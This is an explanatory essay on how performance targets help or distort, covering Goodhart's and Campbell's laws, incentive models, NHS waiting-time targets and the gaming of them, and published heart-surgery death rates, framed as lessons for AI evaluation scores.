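# When performance measures help and when they distort, and what this means for AI evaluation scores

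## How a useful measure becomes a misleading one

A performance indicator is a number that people use to judge how well a person, an organisation or a system does its work. Hospitals count deaths after surgery, schools count the pupils who pass a reading test, and police forces count the crimes they solve. Managers and governments have often tied pay, promotion or public reputation to such numbers. Sometimes the work improved, sometimes only the number did, and sometimes the number improved while the work got worse. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem with their models' test scores. Economists, psychologists and historians have long argued about which result to expect, and AI companies can draw on that debate.

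Suppose an employment office counts how many job-seekers each interviewer sees in a month. The count is an indicator. It becomes a target once the office tells, pays or trains the interviewer to reach a certain level, and the stakes are whatever the interviewer gains or loses by the result. The psychologist Donald Campbell's *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) draws on research by the sociologist Peter Blau into how government offices rated their staff. When one employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, the interviews became quick and ineffective. Rating staff by the number of people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the people who were easiest to place and neglect those who most needed help.

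Choosing the easy cases is gaming, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the purpose behind it, or that harm it. The hurried interviews are closer to effort diversion, in which people neglect unmeasured work because the reward attaches to measured work. Effort diversion does not require dishonesty, since an interviewer who cuts every conversation short to see more people may believe that the office wants this, and may be right. The office could also put the same count to diagnostic use, which means using it to find out what is wrong and where to look, with no target, reward or penalty attached. For example, the head of the office might notice that placements have dropped in one district and go there to ask why.

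### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about targets began as a joke about monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable, meaning whether the amount people held had a stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. In 1970 the relationship seemed stable for both narrow money (M1) and a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971, because if the relationship was stable, interest rates alone could control the growth of money.

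Within a couple of years the relationship for broad money had broken down, while the one for M1 held. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart traces much of the failure to the new regime. Once free of the controls, banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and redepositing it. Similar breakdowns occurred in other developed countries, and the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated this as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

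In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart (2018) calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "some limited empirical observation". Economists had a related but more rigorous argument, the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their behaviour when the authorities change the rules, so relationships estimated under the old rules stop holding. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, from *'Improving ratings'*, which dealt with the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's, and it makes a much stronger claim because it omits his qualifier "tend to".

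Campbell reached a similar conclusion from work on evaluating social programmes. In the 1979 paper (reprinted in 2011), he offers two "pessimistic laws", at least for the United States. The first is that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it. The second is that heavier use also makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

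Pressure to raise police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, both corrupted the rates and damaged justice. Campbell takes the evidence from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Some officers failed to record complaints, or put off recording them until they had solved the crime. The damage to justice came through plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of those confessions were false.

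Neither law implies that every target fails. Goodhart was writing about statistical relationships during a few turbulent years, when an oil shock and a property boom were among the other possible causes of their breakdown. Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", and he named two indicators, the census and the American cost-of-living index, that seemed "relatively immune to distortion". The census is a weak exception, because politicians had made little use of it until shortly before he wrote. The index is a better one, because Campbell counted it among the figures with an established place in political decisions, yet it still seemed to resist distortion.

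A loss of accuracy in an indicator also doesn't prove that the target did harm, because the work being measured may have improved. A hospital might understate its waiting times slightly and still treat patients sooner, which is one reason the English health service's waiting-time targets are hard to judge. Goodhart and Campbell explained where the losses come from, but judging whether a target did good on balance also requires weighing the gains.

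### Several tasks, one measure

Economists call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. In the standard models, the agent had a single task, so a stronger reward led to more work, and its main drawback was that it made the agent's income riskier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, some of which the principal can't measure. A reward then also affects how the agent divides attention among the tasks.

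Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop the things that standardised tests miss, such as curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. Both could be right, and the result depends on how much harder teachers work and how much they drop.

Suppose a teacher spends *a* hours on work that the test measures and *b* hours on work that it does not, and the value of the teaching is 2√*a* + 2√*b*. The square roots mean that each extra hour on either kind of work adds less value than the one before.

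| Reward for measured work | Measured hours (*a*) | Unmeasured hours (*b*) | Total hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 8.94 |
| Weak | 7 | 5 | 12 | 9.76 |
| Strong | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7.48 |

The weak reward adds two hours of work and leaves unmeasured work unchanged. The strong reward adds four hours in total but leaves the pupils worse off than no reward at all, because the teacher drops all five hours of unmeasured work. The value of measured work rises from 4.47 to 7.48, so an official who looked only at test results would see an improvement of about two thirds. But the pupils lose the entire value of the unmeasured work, which was 4.47. With *b* at zero, the teacher would have to spend twenty hours on tested material to restore the original total value of 8.94.

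A target therefore helps when it adds more effort than it diverts, with each hour counted at what it is worth. (The table leaves out the cost of the reward and the burden of longer hours on the teacher, and both would count against the target.)

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general formula for the best reward. Where the measure carries no random error, and the agent does some of both tasks, it comes down to

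reward = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured work that the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If the two tasks do not compete, *d* is zero and the principal should reward measured work at its full value. As *d* grows, the best reward shrinks, and it can reach zero even when the measure is perfectly reliable. *d* can also be negative, as when drilling pupils in basic skills makes it easier to teach them to think. The best reward for drilling is then more than its direct value.

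The weak reward in the table works only because the teacher keeps spending five hours on unmeasured work. In the model, this is partly because people enjoy some work enough to do it without any incentive. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also study a case in which the agent finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. In that case, even a tiny reward for one task leads the agent to put all their effort into it.

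They prove the consequence using the example of a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail, and without those the job is worth nothing to the owner. On a fixed wage, the builder is willing to work a normal day and does not mind how the owner divides it. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, the builder attends only to punctuality and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for punctuality would make the builder neglect finishing on time, so the best contract is a fixed wage.

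How closely real teachers or doctors resemble that builder is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about targets depends on the answer. People who think professional conscience protects unmeasured work will expect moderate targets to do good, while those who think attention follows reward will expect harm from nearly any target that leaves out something important. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and that those that do often watch quality closely. This is some evidence that employers act as if diversion were a real danger, which fits the model but does not test it.

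In the model, an employer can also avoid the problem without weakening rewards, by putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and tying pay strongly to results only in the first. In a school, one teacher might drill basic skills for a bonus while a colleague on a flat salary taught essay writing. The bonus would not lead the first teacher to neglect essay writing, because teaching it would no longer be part of that teacher's job.

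### Putting judgement beside the number

Jobs often can't be split, and the usual alternative is to have someone assess the work. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, worked out when this helps. Their 1993 working paper starts with firms whose employees did what they were paid to do, with bad results. The food company Heinz gave its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose on the previous year, and the managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services before receiving them. At Sears, mechanics on commission talked customers into repairs they did not need. Baker and colleagues blame these episodes on pay that depended on the wrong measure, not on performance pay as such.

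In their model, people can recognise a worker's real contribution to the firm, but nobody could prove it in court. The firm can prove a rougher, objective measure. On an average day, effort raises the measure and the real contribution equally. But on some days a little effort raises the measure a lot and does the firm no good, and on others good work barely raises it. Only the worker knows which sort of day it is. If *v* is the variance of this mismatch, and a bonus of 1 would be right for a perfect measure, the best bonus based on the objective measure alone is 1/(1 + *v*). The firm should therefore pay the full bonus when there is no mismatch, half when the variance is 1, and less as the measure becomes more exploitable.

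A supervisor's assessment can recover some of what the firm gives up by paying less. The supervisor may reward the contribution itself, including help given to colleagues or quality that the measure misses. Or the supervisor may keep the objective score and decide afterwards how much it should count, marking down a high score that came too easily.

The assessor has to be close enough to the work to see both what the worker did and what chances the worker had. The worker also has to trust the firm, because no court will enforce a promise to pay for "cooperation" or "good judgement". According to Baker and colleagues, the firm keeps its word only if the future profits it would lose when workers stopped believing it are worth more than the bonus it would save today. Assessors can also be biased, and workers who learn a supervisor's tastes can play to them, just as they can game a number. Baker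 and colleagues suggest using several assessors whose biases differ, as universities do when a committee decides on a promotion.

Their least expected result is that an objective measure can either rule out judgement or work alongside it. If the objective measure is nearly perfect, the firm can't credibly promise rewards based on judgement, because it could break those promises, rely on the number instead and lose little. In other conditions the two support each other, because a decent objective measure makes the working relationship more profitable. The firm then has more to lose by cheating, so its promises become more believable.

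Baker and colleagues' main illustration is the welding-equipment maker Lincoln Electric. In a typical year its workers earned about half their pay by the piece and half from a bonus that depended on their supervisors' ratings of things like dependability and ideas, and their productivity was more than twice the industry average. This is a single firm, chosen because it fits the argument, so it shows that the combination can work but gives little evidence of how often it does. They also use a composite law firm to show how relying on judgement can stop working as a firm grows. While the firm was small, the founders knew every partner's work and divided the profits as they saw fit. As it grew, no small group could know enough, partners lost confidence in the assessments, and the firm moved towards formal data on hours and fees.

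### Diagnosis or reward

The historian Jerry Muller (2018) goes further and doubts that rewards should be tied to measures at all in much professional work. He criticises what he calls metric fixation, the belief that organisations can and should replace experienced judgement with standardised numbers, and that the best way to motivate people is to attach rewards and penalties to those numbers. He does not object to measurement itself, but thinks it matters whether practitioners use the data to improve their own work or outsiders use it to reward and punish them.

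Muller contrasts using measures for diagnosis with tying rewards to them. A police department can use crime reports to decide where to send its cars, but if promotion depends on the rate of major crime, some officers will leave crimes unrecorded or record them as minor ones. Surgeons can learn from each other by comparing their results, but if those results are public and affect income and reputation, some surgeons will refuse the patients most likely to die. In Muller's view, rewards also do subtler harm, because people held to fixed goals take fewer risks. He points to the analysts who found Osama bin Laden after years in which any measure of their output would have been zero.

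The pairs are persuasive illustrations, but they vary two things at once: who uses the data, and whether it has consequences. The two don't always go together. In Campbell's clearest case, an experiment in Texarkana, private teaching contractors were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and they taught the answers to items that were going to be on the final test. An outside evaluator discovered this, and Campbell concluded that social programmes need permanent watchdogs of this kind. Outsiders may therefore cause gaming when they hand out rewards, but the gaming may go undetected unless outsiders check the figures.

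Diagnosis also has the weakness that nobody has to act on it, which Muller's argument tends to obscure. In the teaching example, giving up all rewards means staying at 8.94 when 9.76 was within reach. Giving up rewards loses little where practitioners already want to improve and lack only information, but it may lose a lot where they are comfortable with how things are.

This objection does not affect Muller's other point, that measurement "demands judgment" because somebody has to decide what to measure, what a result means, who sees it and whether to attach a reward. A target moves those decisions to the people who design it, who may know less about the work.

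### Six questions to ask of a target

Between them these writers suggest what to look at when a target has succeeded or failed. Their points come down to six questions.

1. What is left unmeasured? The danger depends on how much the missing work is worth and on whether it competes with the measured work for the same hours.

2. How high are the stakes? A weak reward may add effort where a strong one mainly redirects it. Stakes include reputation as well as money, so publishing a score can raise them even if nobody's pay changes.

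3. Who checks the data? Evasion of the police clearance rate was hard to catch because no independent record of complaints existed. A check by the authority that set the target may not be enough, either. As Goodhart observes, authorities like to show that their targets have worked, and may hold back when they notice manipulation. One stronger check is an audit test, a second measure of the same thing with low stakes and hidden content.

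4. How predictable is the test? The Texarkana contractors could teach the answers because they knew which questions were coming. The less people know about the exact content, the more they have to improve the general ability in order to raise the score.

5. What part does expert judgement play? It matters whether the experts see the work itself or only the figures, and whether their view can change the outcome. An assessor whom management can ignore at no cost will not correct much.

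6. Can anyone change the measure or drop it? Replacing a bad target is no cure if the new one is just as narrow. Campbell tells of Soviet factories that made the largest nails when planners set goals by weight and the smallest when they set goals by number. Frequent changes have a cost too: Lincoln Electric promised to alter its piece rates only after important technical innovations, since workers who expect a good year to bring a lower rate have a reason to hold back. But an organisation that cannot let go of a measure will go on steering by it after it has stopped working. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, is supposed to have said of his own bank's experience: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

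### The same terms applied to AI

An AI evaluation score is the result of a standard test of an AI model's abilities or behaviour. Developers use these scores to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. They also use them while building the model, and a score becomes a training target when developers train the model, or repeatedly redesign its training, to raise that score.

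## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

English hospitals make a good first case because the government attached much greater consequences to its targets from 2000, while Scotland and Wales, with much the same health service, did not. Taxes fund the National Health Service (NHS) and patients pay nothing for hospital care, so for decades hospitals rationed planned treatment by making people wait. Someone who needed an operation saw a family doctor, waited to see a specialist, and then waited again for admission. In the early 1990s the wait for admission could exceed two years. In 2000 the government promised to cut the maximum wait from 18 months to six months by the end of 2005, tightening the limit each year.

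### Stars and sackings

From 2001 to 2005 every hospital trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, received a yearly score of zero to three stars. About 50 targets and indicators fed into the score, but a few "key targets" counted most. Six of the nine key targets for general hospitals concerned waiting, and the other three covered finances, cleanliness and the working lives of staff (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, *Naming and shaming*, 2009). A trust that failed on its key targets got no stars, and the press reported it as failing. Twelve trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Three-star trusts won public praise and more freedom from central control. Before the star ratings, a hospital with long waits could hope for extra money to deal with them, and Welsh managers continued to expect such money.

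Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, argue that published scores work because they can damage reputations. They cite a Wisconsin experiment in which researchers ranked 24 hospitals on quality of care, publicised some hospitals' results widely, gave others' results only to the managers, and gave a third group no report. The hospitals with public results made significantly greater efforts to improve than either other group. Patients did not leave the low-ranked hospitals, and managers had not expected them to, but the managers worried about how their hospitals looked. The private reports, which were close to the diagnostic use that Muller recommends, prompted less action than the public ones.

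From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After this became a key target in the star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70% by the end of 2002–03. The other UK countries adopted the target without any ranking and missed it by wide margins. The target was the same in each case and only the stakes differed, so the stakes probably explain most of the difference in reported results.

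### The reported gains

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) assembled the evidence on both sides up to 2004. Gwyn Bevan had helped to develop the star ratings while on secondment to the health inspectorate, according to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, an account of his research by his university, LSE.

The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. The National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, also found signs that patients were more satisfied. For planned admissions, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months at the end of March 2003. In Scotland, 10% of people on the waiting list had waited that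 long, as had 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

### The distortions

Organisations supplied much of the data for their own star ratings, and some of it was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. When a service records its times honestly, the number of calls answered in each successive minute declines unevenly, with no break at the target. In some trusts they found a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes.

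The definition of an emergency was also open to interpretation. Some ambulance trusts put fewer than 10% of their calls in the life-threatening category and others more than half, and services disagreed about when to start timing a response. There were strong allegations that some trusts had moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more people in time. Rural patients would then have waited longer while the overall percentage of calls reached in time rose.

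Emergency departments found other ways to meet the four-hour target. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours, which tied up vehicles that other people needed. A separate target required emergency patients to reach a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

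In 2004–05, official figures put the share of patients dealt with within the four-hour target at 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 19-point gap.

The most serious harm came from a target whose figures were probably accurate. A large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher. The multitask model predicts this kind of effort diversion. The clinic had a limited number of appointments, and the target gave it a reason to take them from existing patients.

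### Dials, tin openers and the audit hole

Bevan and Hood explain why such things can go unnoticed by using a distinction from an earlier book on performance indicators. A few indicators are dials, which measure something well enough for a manager to act on the reading. Most are tin openers, which only help a manager decide where to look. A hospital's raw death rate is a tin opener, because a high figure may mean poor care or may mean that the hospital takes the sickest patients. There were no usable data on much of what matters in medicine, including whether treatment helped the patient.

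A waiting time is a less direct measure of performance than it seems if staff can decide which calls count as emergencies and when the clock starts. The government nevertheless treated waiting times as direct measures. Combining the figures into star ratings made matters worse, because the public could easily take three stars to mean good medical care. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

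When a trust reports that it has met its targets, any one of four things may have happened:

1. The trust is doing well at everything, including the work that nobody measures.
2. The measured work is as good as reported, but the trust has let unmeasured work fall to an unacceptable level. The eye clinic is an example.
3. The figures are correct, but the action behind them defeats the purpose of the target, as when a patient waits in an ambulance so that the clock in the emergency department does not start.
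4. The trust missed the target and hid the fact by stretching definitions or inventing data.

An official who sees only the report cannot tell these cases apart. The official could make a good guess if they knew how many managers were inclined to game the targets, but nobody knew that number, and it may not have been stable. Bevan and Hood suspect that some honest managers began to game the targets too after seeing less scrupulous neighbours get better ratings.

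The health service had more than 20 regulators and inspectors, but none of them systematically audited the figures behind the star ratings, a gap Bevan and Hood call an "audit hole". In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier inquiry had found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and five of those cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. Ministers had little reason to look harder, since evidence of gaming would have undermined their own success. Bevan and Hood compare them with the supervisors of Soviet factories, who answered for the same production figures as the managers and so tended to go along with the cheating.

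Their first remedy is to make assessment less predictable. The government would publish its procedures in advance and the full details afterwards, but trusts would not know beforehand exactly what it would measure or when. Similarly, drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which are switched on. A hospital gains little by bringing in extra staff for one week if it does not know which week will be measured.

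Unpredictability matters most when the person under scrutiny is determined to hide something. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statisticians later showed that a check on death rates in family practices would have identified him by 1988. But they ran the check on records made when Shipman did not know anyone would use them this way. If he had known the threshold, he would probably have stayed below it.

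Bevan and Hood also want an independent body to audit the data, and inspectors who make unannounced visits and talk to patients and staff. Staff in a failing unit often know that it is failing, and studies of nursing homes in the United States and Australia found that a staff member gave inspectors a useful tip on most inspections. Bevan and Hood report no trial of these remedies and expect them to reduce gaming but not eliminate it. When they wrote, the government was moving instead towards self-assessment and surveillance based on existing data.

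### Whether patients benefited

Bevan and Hood said that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real or how much unmeasured harm offset it. Several teams of economists have since tried to find out by comparing the UK countries, which had adopted different policies.

Carol Propper's team compared England with Scotland using difference-in-differences. They subtracted the change in Scotland's waiting times from the change in England's over the same years after the policy began, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. The method works only if waiting times in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the policy. They had done so before 1999, when the UK government handed control of health policy in Scotland and Wales to new national governments.

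The comparison needs care because the two countries counted their patients differently. Scotland's published figures covered only about 79,000 of the roughly 109,000 people waiting there in December 2002. They left out, among others, people whom hospitals had classed as unavailable or of low clinical priority. On the published count almost nobody in Scotland waited more than a year, so the 10% that Bevan and Hood report depends on who is included. Propper, Sutton and colleagues found in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007) that England improved relative to Scotland whichever count they used. Even on the less favourable counts, the policy cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about 20%, the share waiting more than nine months by 35%, and the share waiting more than 12 months by 60%.

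Scotland had its own 12-month guarantee, but it published no waiting times by hospital and dismissed nobody for missing the guarantee. The estimates therefore measure the combined effect of targets, publicity and threats to managers' jobs, rather than the effect of targets alone.

In a second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) looked at whether these gains had harmed other aspects of care. They estimate that the policy cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceed, by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals did not shorten waits by turning people away. The team found no fall in emergency admissions and no sign that hospitals were sending patients home sooner. Death rates within 30 days of admission did not worsen relative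 to Scotland, and for heart attack patients they fell by 2.1 percentage points.

The targets themselves may not explain the fall in deaths. Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with one another and found that those under more pressure from the targets had neither higher nor lower death rates. They measured pressure as the share of waiting patients who would pass the limit within three months unless the hospital treated them. For each extra percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter. It also removed about 14 more people from the list and suspended about eight more, which stopped the count of their waiting time.

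For every two extra patients that hospitals under pressure admitted, roughly one more dropped out of the waiting-list count, at least temporarily. Some of those people will have recovered, died or gone elsewhere for treatment, and it is legitimate to take them off the list. Propper and colleagues think the practice was either proper upkeep of the list or too small to affect patients overall. But they concede that their measures of quality are crude and cover only people whom hospitals treated, so a patient wrongly removed from the list would not appear in them.

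Besley and colleagues compared England with Wales and estimated that the nine-month target cut the number of people waiting between nine and 12 months by 67% at a typical English trust. They also found some evidence that English hospitals at first reordered their waiting lists to meet the targets, which lengthened the average wait. Propper and colleagues found no such reordering, and the disagreement has not been resolved.

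### Deaths under the four-hour target

*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) used data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006 to test whether the four-hour target led to gaming or diverted effort from other work. It found that waits fell dramatically, with no evidence of any of the harmful effects that critics had predicted. An earlier study of temporary bonus schemes, *Effort as Investment* (Friedman and Kelman, 2007), found that hospitals performed better before and after the bonus periods as well as during them. This suggests that many hospitals had changed how they worked, rather than only bringing in extra staff for the days that counted.

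The strongest evidence that the target helped patients concerns deaths. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) studied 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The star ratings had ended by then, but managers could still lose their jobs over the four-hour target, and hospitals paid fines for missing it. Every hospital in England was subject to the target, and no systematic records of waiting times existed from before it, so the study could not make a before-and-after comparison.

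Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's effect from the distribution of times patients spent in the emergency department, which has a large spike just before four hours and a shortage of patients just after. They fitted a smooth curve to the times well below and well above the limit, and used it to estimate what the distribution around four hours would have been without a target. On this estimate, the target shortened the visits of affected patients by 21 minutes on average. Patients who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours left 59 minutes sooner.

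Comparing death rates was harder, because the target changed which patients left before four hours as well as how staff treated them. Gruber and colleagues therefore estimated what the death rate would have been for the new mix of patients if the target had not affected their care. The actual rate was 14% lower within 30 days and 3% lower after a year.

The estimate assumes that the patients staff hurried through were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours without the target. Age and other recorded characteristics support this assumption. But if doctors tended to hurry patients whose prospects were better in ways the records do not capture, the true benefit would be smaller.

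The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards, and many of the extra admissions seem to have served mainly to end the measured wait. The extra admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%. The evidence suggests that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, reduced deaths. The fall in deaths varied with how severely ill patients were, which affected how much time the target saved them, but not with how crowded the wards were, which affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. Gruber and colleagues judge the reduction in deaths to be good value even with the added cost.

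They also checked whether false records caused the spike at four hours. Accurately recorded times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and on that test staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of the times. A similar spike in ambulance times was a sign of altered records. A spike at the target therefore needs further investigation to show whether staff changed the work or only the records.

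### How both accounts can be right

The service can improve on average even if a minority of trusts game the targets. In Bevan and Hood's sources, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed, depending on the target. The patient surveys come close to an audit test because patients gained nothing by their answers, and they are evidence of both gaming and improvement. The share of patients who said they had got through the emergency department within four hours rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The service was improving, though the official figures exaggerated how good it was.

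The two sides also used different evidence. Economists working with national records can detect a change in deaths or admissions across millions of patients. They would miss 25 people losing their sight at one hospital, because blindness does not appear in death rates and those patients were waiting for outpatient appointments. Inquiries and inspections find such cases but cannot show how common they are. The national studies' finding of "no evidence of harm" therefore applies only to the kinds of harm their data record. It rules out a good deal, but the data do not cover much of what the critics feared.

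The conditions were also unusually favourable. Patients value shorter waits in themselves, and in an emergency a shorter wait can save lives, so hospitals that met the targets without gaming them were helping patients. Propper and colleagues add that staff and the public agreed that waits were too long, and that the government had announced its limits years in advance, which gave hospitals time to reorganise. Because the timetable was published, beating one year's target did not lead to a harsher one the next, as it often did for Soviet managers. NHS funding also grew by about 5% a year in real terms, so hospitals could treat more waiting patients without taking as much from other patients. The estimates hold after controlling for spending, but a hospital with a frozen budget might have responded to the same threats with more gaming.

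According to LSE's summary, Bevan later concluded that targets with sanctions can work where they directly measure an important part of performance and are difficult to game. Where a target is only a proxy, as in policing, it may fail because of gaming. He counts ambulance response times among the targets that can work, which is hard to reconcile with a third of trusts having corrected theirs. Waiting times seem to have been hard to game only where someone checked the recorded times.

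### The four-hour target in 2026

The four-hour target is still in force, but at a lower level. The government asked hospitals to deal with 78% of emergency patients within four hours by March 2026, compared with 95% at the time of Gruber and colleagues' study. The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026) reports a figure of 72.5% for January. NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026) reports 77.1% for March, just short of the target and the best result since July 2021.

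A five-hour stay and a fifteen-hour stay count the same in the four-hour percentage. In January a record 71,517 people waited more than 12 hours for a bed after the decision to admit them. NHS England has also begun to publish four-hour results for individual hospitals, which brings back some of the old pressure on their reputations. The first results, reported in The Independent's *NHS hospital performance in England* (2025), ranged from 29.0% at Kingston Hospital in London to 96.7% at Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital.

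## Heart surgery death rates, published and confidential

Unlike the English waiting-time targets, heart surgery allows a comparison between public and private use of the same indicator. From 1990, New York State published death rates after coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. In the same years, surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont shared similar figures among themselves and used them to look for ways to improve. Comparing the two programmes comes close to testing Muller's claim that surgeons learn from shared results but turn away risky patients once the results are public.

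### Observed and expected deaths

Risk adjustment is meant to make death rates fair to surgeons who operate on the sickest patients. Analysts use records of past operations to estimate how age, diabetes, a recent heart attack and other recorded factors affect a patient's chance of dying. They add up the estimated chances for all of one surgeon's patients to get the number of deaths expected if the surgeon's results were average, then compare that with the number of patients who died.

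Suppose low-risk patients have a 1% chance of dying, high-risk patients have a 6% chance, and the state average is 2%. Two surgeons each perform 100 operations in a year.

| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Observed ÷ expected | Risk-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 90 | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 2.7% |
| Surgeon B | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.86 | 1.7% |

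The risk-adjusted rate is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, multiplied by the state average death rate. Surgeon B's raw death rate is higher than surgeon A's, 3% against 2%, but B's adjusted rate is lower. If one more of A's patients had survived, A's adjusted rate would have been 1.3%, lower than B's.

In north-west England, 30 surgeons performed 25,730 bypass operations in eight years, a little over 100 per surgeon per year (Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues, 2007, *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes*). At 100 operations a year, a surgeon whose patients each have a 2% risk of dying will, by chance alone, have no deaths in about 13% of years and four or more in about 14%. A surgeon who is twice as dangerous will still have two deaths or fewer in about 23% of years. Pooling several years makes the figures more reliable but less up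 to date. *Cardiac surgery report cards* (Shahian, Normand and colleagues, 2001) concluded that the statistical methods then in use did not justify the accuracy that the published reports implied.

### New York's falling death rate

New York began compiling heart surgery death rates in 1989 and released results for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon from 1992. Between 1989 and 1992, the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. It fell among hospitals and surgeons with good, middling and poor records, according to a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*.

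Mark Chassin, a former New York State health commissioner, says the published data prompted many hospitals to improve their heart surgery programmes. Patients choosing better hospitals or surgeons probably had little to do with it. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found that hospitals and surgeons with better results did not gain market share, although an earlier study had found that they did. It also found that the surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Their departure would have helped patients if they were poor surgeons, but each surgeon had so few deaths that some may only have been unlucky.

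Death rates also fell in places that did not publish them. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) examined Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting. The death rate after bypass surgery there fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.3% in 1994. After risk adjustment, the drop was 42%, about the same as New York's over a similar period.

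*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that New York had nevertheless improved faster than the country as a whole. Among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally between 1987 and 1992. On these figures, more than half of New York's improvement matched a national trend, so the reporting programme could have caused at most the rest.

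Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* adds some support for such programmes. Of the regions studied, only New Jersey started one between 1994 and 1999, and it was also the only one where risk-adjusted deaths fell significantly in those years.

### The patients surgeons turned away

The death rate among surgical patients falls when surgeons operate better, but it can also fall when they choose healthier patients. Risk adjustment can account only for differences that the database records. The database may list two patients simply as diabetic, while a surgeon who has examined them can tell that one is much sicker. Suppose the sicker patient's predicted risk of death is 6% but the true risk is 12%. A surgeon who accepts many such patients can expect about twice as many deaths among them as predicted, which makes the surgeon's figures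 worse.

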